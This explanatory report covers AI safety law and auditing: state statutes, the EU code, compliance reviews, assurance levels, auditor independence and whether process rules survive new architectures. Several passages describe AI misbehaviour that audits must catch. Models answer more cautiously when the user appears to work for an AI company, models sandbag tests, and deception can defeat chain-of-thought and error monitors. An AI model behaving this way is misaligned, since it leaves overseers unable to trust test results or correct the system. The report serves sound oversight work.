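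The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who know about the safety of such models. The developer must give access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, though it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. This access requirement is stronger than the one for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, who may in some cases issue a certificate without seeing material that the client withholds.

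The auditor then writes a report on whether the company has "substantially complied" with its duties on frameworks and model reports. The report must describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

Because one of those duties is to follow the framework, the auditor has to check whether the company ran the tests it promised, but the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether the tests were good. Audits must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but barely exist yet for AI safety. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an October 2026 article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports two California measures that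 may help. One directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for AI auditors, and the other creates a register of auditors and bars anyone not on it from selling AI audits.

A company that signs the European code must normally have independent external evaluators test the model itself, and *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki sets out the two exemptions. A company may skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, which it shows by comparing the two models' benchmark scores and architecture. It is also exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

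A change of architecture would make one of these exemptions harder to claim and the other easier. The developer of a planner built on a learned model of the world could hardly argue that the planner resembles a language model that has already passed. But the developer could more easily argue that no qualified evaluator exists, because few people outside the company would know how to test such a system. The models that outsiders know least about might therefore go without outside evaluation.

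### The European code's demands on the framework

The safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, specifies what a framework must contain in much more detail than the state laws do. The company must define measurable tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also describe the safeguards required at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

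Before putting a model on the market, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and begins again. The decision must include a safety margin for the limits of the company's tests and for the chance that safeguards fail. If the risks are still unacceptable, the company may not proceed. None of the three state laws contains such a prohibition. A developer in California that found a catastrophic risk and released the model anyway would break SB 53 only if its own framework ruled out the release, it misled the public, or it failed to report.

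The company sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its score. The company must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

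### Two layers

All these instruments, whether laws or codes, require a company to have a safety framework, cover certain subjects in it and follow it. In the framework, the company decides which capabilities matter, which test detects each of them, and which safeguard follows from a bad result.

A company's framework might say that before any release, staff will test the model on 500 difficult questions about cultivating and spreading pathogens, and that if it answers more than 60 per cent correctly, the company will block such answers and limit access to vetted users. SB 53 does not mention pathogen questions or a pass mark, but it requires the company to keep the commitment once it is published. If the company skips the test, or releases a model that scored 70 per cent without the promised safeguards, California's attorney general can sue.

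If the company had promised only to "evaluate biological risks as appropriate", it would be hard to prove that it had broken this promise. A law that punishes broken commitments therefore gives companies a reason to make them vague, because the company with the most exact framework takes on the most legal risk. New York's demand for detail and the European requirement that risk tiers be measurable both counter this incentive.

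The company can also change the commitment. If it raises the pass mark from 60 to 80 per cent, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not need permission, and SB 53 sets no standard for the justification beyond the general ban on misleading statements.

The state laws look so independent of architecture largely because their drafters left the technical content to the companies. A new kind of model therefore mostly requires changes to the company's framework rather than to the statute. If the next model does not answer questions in words, the 500 questions are useless, and the company has to write another test or delete the commitment, either of which can comply with SB 53.

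SB 53, like ISO/IEC 42001, leaves the company to decide when an agent that keeps learning after release has changed substantially. The law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but the company's own framework describes how the company makes that decision.

### Which commitments depend on language models

A company that signs the European code must explain in its framework how it will carry out the measures in the safety chapter, so those measures are a good example of what such a framework commits a developer to. The table separates the commitments that name no technique from the methods, listed alongside them, that suit language models.

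| Subject | Commitment that names no technique | Method that suits language models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Use state-of-the-art evaluations appropriate to the model and the risk | Sets of questions and answers |
| Monitoring after release | Gather information on what the model can do, tends to do and causes | Monitor hidden chains of thought; give outside evaluators the chains of thought, "if available" |
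| Safeguards | Apply safeguards that hold up when people attack them | Train the model to refuse certain requests; remove training data that might make its written reasoning unfaithful |
| Describing the model | Describe its architecture, capabilities and training | List the topics on which it should refuse instructions; supply the system prompt (the standing instructions it reads before a user's message) |
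| Deciding on release | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin | None |
| Responsibility | Assign people to own, monitor and check the management of risk | None |
| Revision | Reassess the framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | None |

Most entries in the right-hand column are examples, which a company may replace. A company has less freedom to replace the requirement to supply a system prompt, which would make little sense for a planner that reads no instructions. The code also lists methods that carry over more easily to other architectures, such as simulation, which suits a planner better than a chatbot.

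The chapter's wording would mostly still apply if architectures changed, but several of its best sources of evidence might be lost. For example, developers must give outside evaluators a model's chains of thought "if available". If a model reasons in vectors, its developer has no chains of thought to share and can meet this commitment without sharing any. The developer would still have to use "appropriate" evaluations, but someone would have to invent them.

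The drafters foresaw changes of this kind. Under Measure 7.5, a Model Report must contain what the AI Office needs to understand material changes in the risks. The examples include novel architectures that markedly improve a model's capabilities, and a chain of thought that has become "less legible by humans". A company must also reassess its whole framework when a change in how it develops models could make the risks unacceptable.

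Measure 7.5 goes further on this subject than the ISO standard or the state laws. An official who learns that a new model's reasoning is unreadable can ask how the company now looks for deception, and can refuse to accept last year's answer. But the measure only requires the company to provide information, and the official may still find that nobody has a good method for detecting deception.

### "Trust but verify", and the weak framework

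*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why SB 53 lets companies write the rules they must follow. Policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may fix bad rules in place because AI changes so fast, but if they wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. The state trusts companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the results, while public bodies check what the companies claim. This approach and the phrase "trust but verify" come from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

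The case for letting companies choose their own methods is stronger because AI architectures may change. Suppose California had passed a law in 2025 requiring every developer to read its models' chains of thought for signs of deception. That would have been sensible for the reasoning models of the day, but for a model that reasons in vectors instead of text, the rule would have been either impossible to obey or, in effect, a ban that nobody had debated. Because the legislature left the method to the company, it does not have to amend the statute each time a method fails.

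SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they do. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments. Employees who work on these risks may take their concerns to the attorney general, and the company may not retaliate. Anyone can read the published frameworks and compare them. But the Act doesn't give any public body the power to test a model or inspect a developer. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice the state still has to make. There is now some record of whether developers have kept to their frameworks.

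Even with perfect verification, a company could satisfy the duty by writing a weak framework and following it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the state laws were necessary steps but "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy", and that developers can revise their commitments at will.

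ARI distinguishes compliance assurance, which checks whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy assurance, which checks whether the framework is good enough. The Illinois audit provides only compliance assurance. In the pathogen example, the auditor could confirm that staff asked all 500 questions and recorded the answers honestly, but would have no duty to object that the questions were too easy. ARI proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for every framework, raise them as safety science improves, and never let a private firm judge adequacy.

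Defenders of the state laws can fairly reply that a company can't write whatever it likes, because its framework must address all ten subjects, including how it incorporates national and international standards. The framework must also be public, so researchers, journalists and rival companies can see that one developer's pass mark is 60 per cent and another's is 90. A company that describes a weak test as a strong one risks a penalty for misleading the public. If the published frameworks turn out to be weak, legislators will have the evidence they need for a stricter law, and SB 53 was meant to provide such evidence.

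This reply is persuasive for the pathogen test, because a biologist can read the questions and judge them. It is much weaker for a deception test, because very few people outside the company could tell whether a 95 per cent pass mark is demanding or meaningless.

ARI's remedy runs into the same difficulty, since a regulator can set a minimum standard for a test only if it knows what a good test looks like. The European code is stricter than the state laws because it requires evaluations to be "at least state-of-the-art", but that standard depends on the methods available. When a new architecture appears, the best method for detecting deception in it may be poor, and a company that uses that method still meets the requirement. The code's remaining protections are its rule against proceeding when the risks are not acceptable and its safety margin for uncertain tests. Applied strictly, these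 would keep a model off the market until someone could test it properly. The company makes that decision first, and the AI Office then has to judge its reasons.

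## What an audit of a developer examines

People use the word "audit" for four different examinations of an AI developer, and a company could publicly describe any of them as an independent audit. A certifier checks the company's management system against a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001. A compliance reviewer checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. A governance auditor studies who makes decisions about risk and whether they have the power to make them properly, and an evaluator tests a model.

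The developer in the earlier example promised to test each model on 500 pathogen questions and add safeguards after a high score. A certifier would ask whether the company has a procedure for approving releases and check a sample of files to see whether staff use it. A compliance reviewer would ask whether staff put all 500 questions to this model, what it scored, and whether they added safeguards if the score was high. A governance auditor would ask whether the manager who signed the approval could have refused it a week before the launch. An evaluator would try to get the model to help with a pathogen.

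If the 500 questions were too easy, the certifier, the reviewer and the governance auditor could each correctly report no problems, and the evaluator could still find that the model is dangerous. Conversely, a company that skipped its tests may have released a harmless model by luck.

| | Question | Evidence and access | Auditor's skills | Form of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of a management system | Does the system conform to the standard? | Procedures, sampled records, interviews; the client may withhold some confidential material | Management systems and the standard itself; some experience of AI | A certificate with a stated scope and term |
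| Compliance review | Did the company do what its safety framework promised? | The framework, test results, release records, interviews, sometimes logs and code | Checking records and controls; enough technical knowledge to recognize the promised test | A finding of compliance, with any departures |
| Governance audit | Do the people responsible for risk have the information and authority they need? | Decision records, incident reports, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Interviewing; internal controls; how organizations fail | Findings and recommendations about the company |
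| Model evaluation | What can the model do, and what does it tend to do? | The model, through its ordinary interface or with access to its internals | Machine learning, test design, methods of attack, and subjects such as biology | Results for one version under stated conditions |

*Auditing large language models* (2023) divides audits into three layers. Governance audits examine the company that supplies a model, model audits examine the model itself, and application audits examine products that use it. The paper describes governance audits as process-oriented and the other two as performance-oriented, much like the distinction between process requirements and technical checks. Certification and compliance review belong mostly to the governance layer. An application audit applies an evaluator's methods to a finished product, such as the pharmacy's chatbot with its instructions, filters and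 access to customer records.

The paper also argues that these audits give effective assurance only when somebody coordinates them. For example, the governance auditor can tell the model evaluator which version of the model the company will release. The governance auditor may also find a deception test in the company's files and need the evaluator to judge whether the test was good.

### Checking a company against its own framework

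*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest guide to compliance reviews. It covers whether a developer follows its safety framework, not whether the framework is adequate. By May 2025, two developers, Anthropic and G42, had committed to commissioning such reviews.

A reviewer can draw on four kinds of information. Structural information, such as the framework and an organization chart, shows how the company means to govern itself. Procedural information, such as the internal report on the pathogen test, shows how it puts those intentions into practice. Operational information, such as interviews with the people who ran the test, shows what staff actually do. Technical information, such as the logged answers, shows how the models and computer systems behave. A company could write a convincing report of a test that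 never took place, but it would be much harder to fabricate 500 logged answers and prepare every employee whom the reviewer might interview.

The reviewer must also turn the framework into something that can be checked. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to do this: apply the text as written, translate it into a list of controls and check each one, or translate it into processes and judge how mature each is. Unlike the pathogen promise, which needs almost no translation, a promise to "evaluate biological risks as appropriate" needs so much that whoever translates it largely decides what the company promised.

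Compliance reviews can differ widely in rigour. In the guide's "minimalist" version, a large accounting firm reads documents about the company's structure. The company then announces that a review has taken place, but doesn't give the result or delay any decision. In the "comprehensive" version, subject experts join the accountants and use all four kinds of information. The company publishes a summary, holds back certain actions until it complies in key areas, and repeats the review every year. An outsider who learns only that a review took place can't tell which version it was.

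Reviews also carry risks for the company. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public firms between 2000 and 2020, and a similar incident at a developer could expose its model weights. But employees sometimes tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

Reviewers rarely have time to read everything, so a good deal depends on sampling. Suppose a developer made 40 release decisions in a year and skipped the promised test in 4 of them. If the reviewer picks 10 files at random, the chance of picking none of the bad ones is

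(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

or about 30 per cent. With 20 files the chance falls to about 5 per cent. This is ordinary audit arithmetic, and it applies to any sort of AI system whose releases one can count. But it assumes that the reviewer has a complete list of the 40 decisions. No sample, however large, will turn up a release that the company left off the list.

### Auditing the company as a whole

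That problem is one reason to look beyond individual releases. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should treat the company as the main unit of analysis, because an auditor can assess one part of it correctly and still misjudge the overall risk. A developer may run dozens of models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the public product is probably the best behaved. An unchanged model can also become more dangerous when engineers loosen a filter or give it a new tool. Even excellent controls on the public product achieve little if a thief can copy the weights and run the model without those controls.

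A governance auditor therefore needs evidence that no test of a model would provide. Records of how the company allocates its computing power, for example, can point to a large training run that nobody mentioned. Interviews can reveal that a formal release committee never refuses a release.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, puts interviews ahead of documents. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports his view that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. The remark is exaggerated, but it explains why the right to question staff matters so much in an audit contract.

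### Testing the model

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and the activity inside the network. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary customer, and often had only days or weeks to do their work.

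A short black-box test can show that a model is dangerous, for example by getting it to write working attack code. It cannot show that the model is safe, because a more skilful person might succeed where the evaluator failed. A careful evaluator who fails would therefore conclude something like "we found no evidence of this ability in three weeks, using these methods".

Even a patient evaluator faces two further difficulties. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that assessors still find it hard to build tests that reliably measure what they want to measure. A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing it. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave leading models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small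 on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user. Newer models no longer do, which makes the problem harder for evaluators to notice.

### Grades of assurance

Because "audited" can mean many things, Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs below are their rough estimates.

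| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system through its interface, with its chain of thought; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, training and test logs, safety documents, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
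| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; major decisions as the company makes them | Collusion, or deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Wholly new ways of evading inspection |

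They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and is meant for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

The scale mostly measures how far the auditor has to take the company's word. At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company states, and at AAL-4 the auditor assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. This is useful to grade, but it differs from how well anyone understands the model. For example, the uncertainties that the proposal lists as remaining at AAL-3 include unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model pursue the goals they intend.

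Even an audit at that level might therefore not settle whether the company's deception test works. The proposal adds technical work at higher levels. At AAL-2, auditors look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and at AAL-3 they do extensive research on the models' internal workings. But more access helps only if someone has a method for interpreting what auditors find.

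### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The two-page accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

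Each company undertook to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment, and that keep models from breaking into computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
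- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs

The structure resembles how large companies handle financial risk. It contains almost nothing about how models work, so a developer could apply it unchanged to any of the three test cases. Unlike California's SB 53, it also calls for an outside assessor.

According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories declared that the four layers would give the public confidence that the technology is "operating as intended". The external auditor, however, checks whether the controls are operating as intended, and a control can work as designed and still miss a deceptive model. The declaration therefore relies on the same inference as the argument that process-based standards carry over to new architectures,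 namely that a company's compliance with rules provides assurance about its systems.

The accord at first set no deadlines, but the six companies accepted some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes them from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

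The companies thus had four weeks to hire auditors, but nobody had defined who qualified as one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not settle who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the accord's terms clearly leave these questions open.

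The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets companies choose between two kinds of expertise. Desai explains that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine governance, controls and evidence. A company could meet the 31 December deadline by hiring either an accounting firm, which will provide something like a compliance review, or a testing laboratory, which may provide a model evaluation.

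The scope of an audit is equally unsettled. In 2021, New York City required audits of AI hiring tools, but the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026).

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor is independent when its findings don't affect what it stands to gain or lose. The rules in the Illinois act and ISO/IEC 42006 address the most obvious conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still believe next year's contract, or access to the next model, depends on a favourable report.

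The small number of leading developers makes this worse. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's fees. If a firm's only clients were five leading AI developers paying equal fees, each would provide 20 per cent of the total. Many of the people best able to do the work also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, and would make people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor.

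Friendship with a developer's staff can compromise an auditor, just as money can. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk staff and the right to publish. Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Krywko quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The access that would make these evaluators well informed would also bring them into daily social contact with the people they assess.

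The best evidence on how much auditor independence matters comes from factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many industrial plants to submit yearly pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to randomly assign 233 of 473 plants in and around two cities to new rules, leaving the other 240 under the old ones.

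Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Engineers then revisited a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

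Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), when the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time also made fewer false reports under the new ones, which gave them a financial reason to be accurate, so a lack of skill can't explain the false reports.

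Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ from one another), and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Presumably their owners feared what the regulator would do with accurate readings.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But its results are a strong argument against the usual arrangement, in which the company under audit picks and pays the auditor. The White House accord and the Illinois act both keep that arrangement. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source at AAL-3 and above. They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator and an industry levy as possible sources, but don't choose among them.

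Two features of the Gujarat scheme may be hard to reproduce for AI. In Gujarat, a regulator with the power to punish read the reports, whereas the accord sends them to a committee of the company's own board. More importantly, the engineers who repeated the readings had instruments that measured particulates. The reform gave auditors a reason to report what their instruments showed. A second team can check a pathogen test by putting the same 500 questions to the same model and comparing scores. But if a model reasons in vectors, even an honest auditor and an honest second team might have no instrument for detecting deception.

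### Auditing the three test cases

Much of an auditor's work would apply to all three test cases. Auditors interview staff, follow a decision from the first warning to the final signature, compare the accounts with the computing bills, and check whether a safety manager can really stop a release. These tasks all concern people and records, so an auditor who can do them at a company that builds language models could do them at one that builds planners after learning some vocabulary. The rules on fees, shareholdings and assignment would also apply to all three.

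If a model reasons without readable text, the compliance reviewer's work barely changes, because the reviewer can still confirm that staff ran whatever test the framework names. An evaluator can still ask questions and grade the answers, because the model still writes its final answer in text. But the evaluator can no longer read the chain of thought, which is part of the access that Brundage and colleagues expect even at AAL-1. The evaluator would instead need to interpret vectors, a different and much rarer skill.

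An agent that keeps learning after release also complicates record-keeping, because counting and sampling releases works only if changes arrive as separate releases. If the agent updates its weights once a day, a three-week evaluation spans 21 versions, and findings about any one of them soon become outdated. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse when a material change occurs, which could be almost immediately for this agent, depending on what counts as material. The auditor could instead examine the learning procedure, for example by feeding poisoned data to a copy and watching what it learns, and could check that somebody monitors the agent and can restore an earlier version. This requires experience in monitoring systems that change, which a specialist in one-off tests may lack.

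A planner built on a learned model of the world may not take prompts, in which case skill at writing adversarial prompts would not help an evaluator test it. People who test robots and control systems in simulation would be more useful. They could read the planner's cost function, but they would also have to find situations in which its predictions go wrong.

Chiodo's rule of thumb is that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because a team can't audit work that none of its members understand. By that rule, if a new architecture requires different engineers, it also requires different auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full time on outside safety evaluations of leading AI systems at the end of 2025, and most of them presumably learned to do this work on language models.

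## Whether rules about process survive a change of architecture

A company that builds a new kind of system can hire new auditors but can't rewrite the rules they apply. The argument that those rules carry over to new architectures has two premises, that the rules govern what developers do and that what developers must do does not depend on architecture. The wording of ISO/IEC 42001 and the state laws mostly supports both premises. Supporters of such rules also have reasons to expect them to outlast any one technology.

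### Why regulate the company

Fixed rules suit products that resemble one another and change slowly, and Coglianese and Crum argue that AI products do neither. People use them for everything from detecting skin cancer to recommending films. The products also differ in how engineers arrange the network's units, in the training data, and in the loss function, the score that developers try to reduce during training. A developer can change any of these from one version to the next.

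A fixed rule can also fail to achieve its purpose. If a regulator forbids developers to use race as a variable, a model can still learn to discriminate by race through postcodes, which often correlate with it. The ban may also prevent developers from checking whether the model discriminates.

Coglianese and Crum prefer "leashes" to "guardrails". A guardrail needs no attention once it is installed, but workers can only install it along a road whose course they know. A leash lets a dog explore, as long as somebody holds the other end. In practice, the leash is a plan-do-check-act cycle, like the one in ISO/IEC 42001, that the firm would have to keep up for as long as the system is in use.

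Coglianese and Crum use the example of a 2018 crash in Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road at night. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but couldn't determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. That reviewer would not have needed to know how the software classified objects. The same request would make sense for a car whose planner uses a learned model of the world.

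Coglianese and Crum accept some fixed rules. For example, a regulator could reasonably require a chatbot to give crisis line details to any user who asks how to self-harm. Rules like this suit hazards that people already understand, and firms have to find the rest through their own risk management. Coglianese and Crum also cite studies in which similar rules reduced pollution and foodborne illness.

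Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar conclusion by asking what a law should regulate. Regulators approve drugs one at a time because what a drugmaker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, and American law often regulates the bank as a whole. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Their models change quickly and depend on continuous monitoring, while the company is "a far older and more stable structure".

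Some risks do not come from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee might sabotage the computers that run safety checks. Requiring developers to guard secrets and vet staff is equally useful whether they build language models or planners.

They also describe a problem that a change of architecture could create. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and a company uses a covered model to discover a more efficient architecture. The company then uses that architecture to train a second model with less computing than the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers the second model because a covered model helped invent its architecture, and whether the answer changes if human researchers did half the work. Lawmakers who regulate the company's activities as a whole avoid these questions,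 because both models belong to the same company.

These are good arguments, but they only show that a rule about a company's conduct is likely to outlast a rule about a model's design or size. The longer-lasting rule can still produce little useful information about later systems. Coglianese and Crum would impose stricter oversight on an architecture known to leak sensitive data, for example by requiring more frequent monitoring. When an architecture is new, the regulator has no record of such problems to go on.

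### Three senses of carrying over

After a change of architecture, a rule can carry over in three senses:

- Its wording still applies, so the company still has the duty.
- The company can still carry out the task.
- The evidence that the task produces is still informative, meaning that a dangerous system would probably have produced a different result from a safe one.

The wording of a duty to test for dangerous capabilities would still apply if a developer replaced its language model with a planner for laboratory robots, because the planner might be able to help make a pathogen. But staff could not put the 500 pathogen questions to a system that doesn't read. They could instead build a simulated laboratory and test whether the planner can complete a forbidden procedure there. Whether the result is informative depends on how closely the simulation resembles a real laboratory. If its virtual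 pipettes behave wrongly, a planner that fails in the simulation may succeed in a real laboratory.

A lawyer can usually settle whether a rule's wording applies to a new architecture, and an engineer can find out whether the task it requires is possible. Judging whether the resulting evidence is informative requires knowing how the system's test results relate to its behaviour in use, and a new architecture can break that relation without anybody noticing. The claim that process rules "carry over" can mean any of these three things, so it is easy to show that the wording applies and then rely on the evidence as if it had been shown to be informative.

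### Four duties and three designs

Nearly all the instruments contain some version of four duties: naming a responsible person, assessing risks before release, testing for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring the system after release.

The requirement to name a responsible person is the easiest to carry over to a new architecture, because the record is about the company and stays accurate whatever the company builds. With a continually learning agent, though, that person must also answer for changes that nobody individually approved, so the job description has to cover what the agent learns as well as what the company ships.

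A risk assessment before release still makes sense for a model that reasons in vectors, because staff can study who will use it, what tools it will have and how its answers could do harm. But they lose evidence about its aims because they can't read its reasoning as text. Taylor and colleagues judged the chain of thought to be the most informative signal available for monitoring current models. They called methods that examine a model's internals "a promising backstop" but found them not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. If a system plans by minimizing a cost function, staff can read that function, but they still have to foresee the situations in which a function that looks sensible would favor a terrible outcome.

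Capability tests remain almost as useful when a model's reasoning becomes unreadable. A model that correctly answers 450 of the 500 pathogen questions has the knowledge, however it reached the answers. A low score is harder to interpret, because there is no written reasoning to check for signs that the model underperformed on purpose. For the learning agent, a test gives good evidence about the version tested, but less about each later version.

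Monitoring changes most. Staff can still watch what a vector-reasoning model does, but Taylor and colleagues regard monitoring actions alone as a floor that is not sufficient on its own. A planner offers a signal that language models lack. It predicts the next state, *P*(*s*_t, *a*_t), before it acts, and afterwards its encoder computes the state that actually followed, *s*_{t+1}. The company can record the size of the difference,

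*e*_t = ‖*P*(*s*_t, *a*_t) − *s*_{t+1}‖

and have the system stop when *e*_t grows too large. A large error warns that the planner has entered conditions it doesn't understand. But a planner that pursues a harmful goal competently will predict the consequences very well, and *e*_t will stay small.

The table gives the result for each duty and design.

| Duty | Model that reasons without readable text | Agent that keeps learning after release | Planner built on a learned model of the world |
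|---|---|---|---|
| Name a responsible person | Applies; feasible; still informative about who answers for the system | The same, if the role covers later changes | Applies; feasible; still informative about who answers for the system |
| Assess risks before release | Applies; feasible; less informative about the model's aims | Applies to the first release; feasible; the evidence goes out of date | Applies; feasible; informative if staff can foresee how the cost function could go wrong |
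| Test for dangerous capabilities | Applies; feasible; a high score is as informative as before, a low score less so | Applies; feasible; informative about the tested version | Applies; feasible only with new tests; informative if the simulation is realistic |
| Monitor after release | Applies; feasible through actions and answers; less informative about intentions | Applies; feasible if staff keep updating the monitors; less informative as the agent changes | Applies; feasible; informative about errors, much less so about harmful goals |

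The third statement in the argument is nearly true of the wording, which applies in every cell, with a reservation about the learning agent's release. It is mostly true of the tasks, most of which are feasible, although some need new methods. It is often false of the evidence, which carries over without reservation only in the top row. That row concerns the company and provides little information about the system's behaviour.

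### General because the company fills in the content

The wording still applies when architectures change largely because it leaves the technical content to the companies. A sceptic could object that lawmakers have only moved the part that goes out of date into a different document, and that "identify the risks and manage them" is general enough to apply to almost any technology.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, makes a version of this criticism, identifying two deficits in rules that require companies to write and follow their own plans. The democratic deficit is that private companies and industry-led standards bodies decide how much risk is acceptable. The technical deficit is that there is no established science of evaluating an AI system's risks or reliably reducing them. She points out that the first deficit matters less in food safety, where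 people understand the risks well. Drug companies can also draw on a science of clinical trials to learn which risks to look for and how to do the statistics. An AI developer testing its own model has much less to draw on, and even less when the architecture is new.

Defenders of process rules can reply, in part, that a duty to look for hazards makes a company assign staff to the search and keep records of what they found, which a regulator can then question. When somebody does invent a good test, the regulator can require the company to add it to its existing plan. Coglianese and Crum accept that firms may "go through the motions", producing analyses and plans only for form's sake, so they want regulators or other outsiders to audit firms. They add that an audit can't succeed unless the firm discloses information about the algorithm's training or operation.

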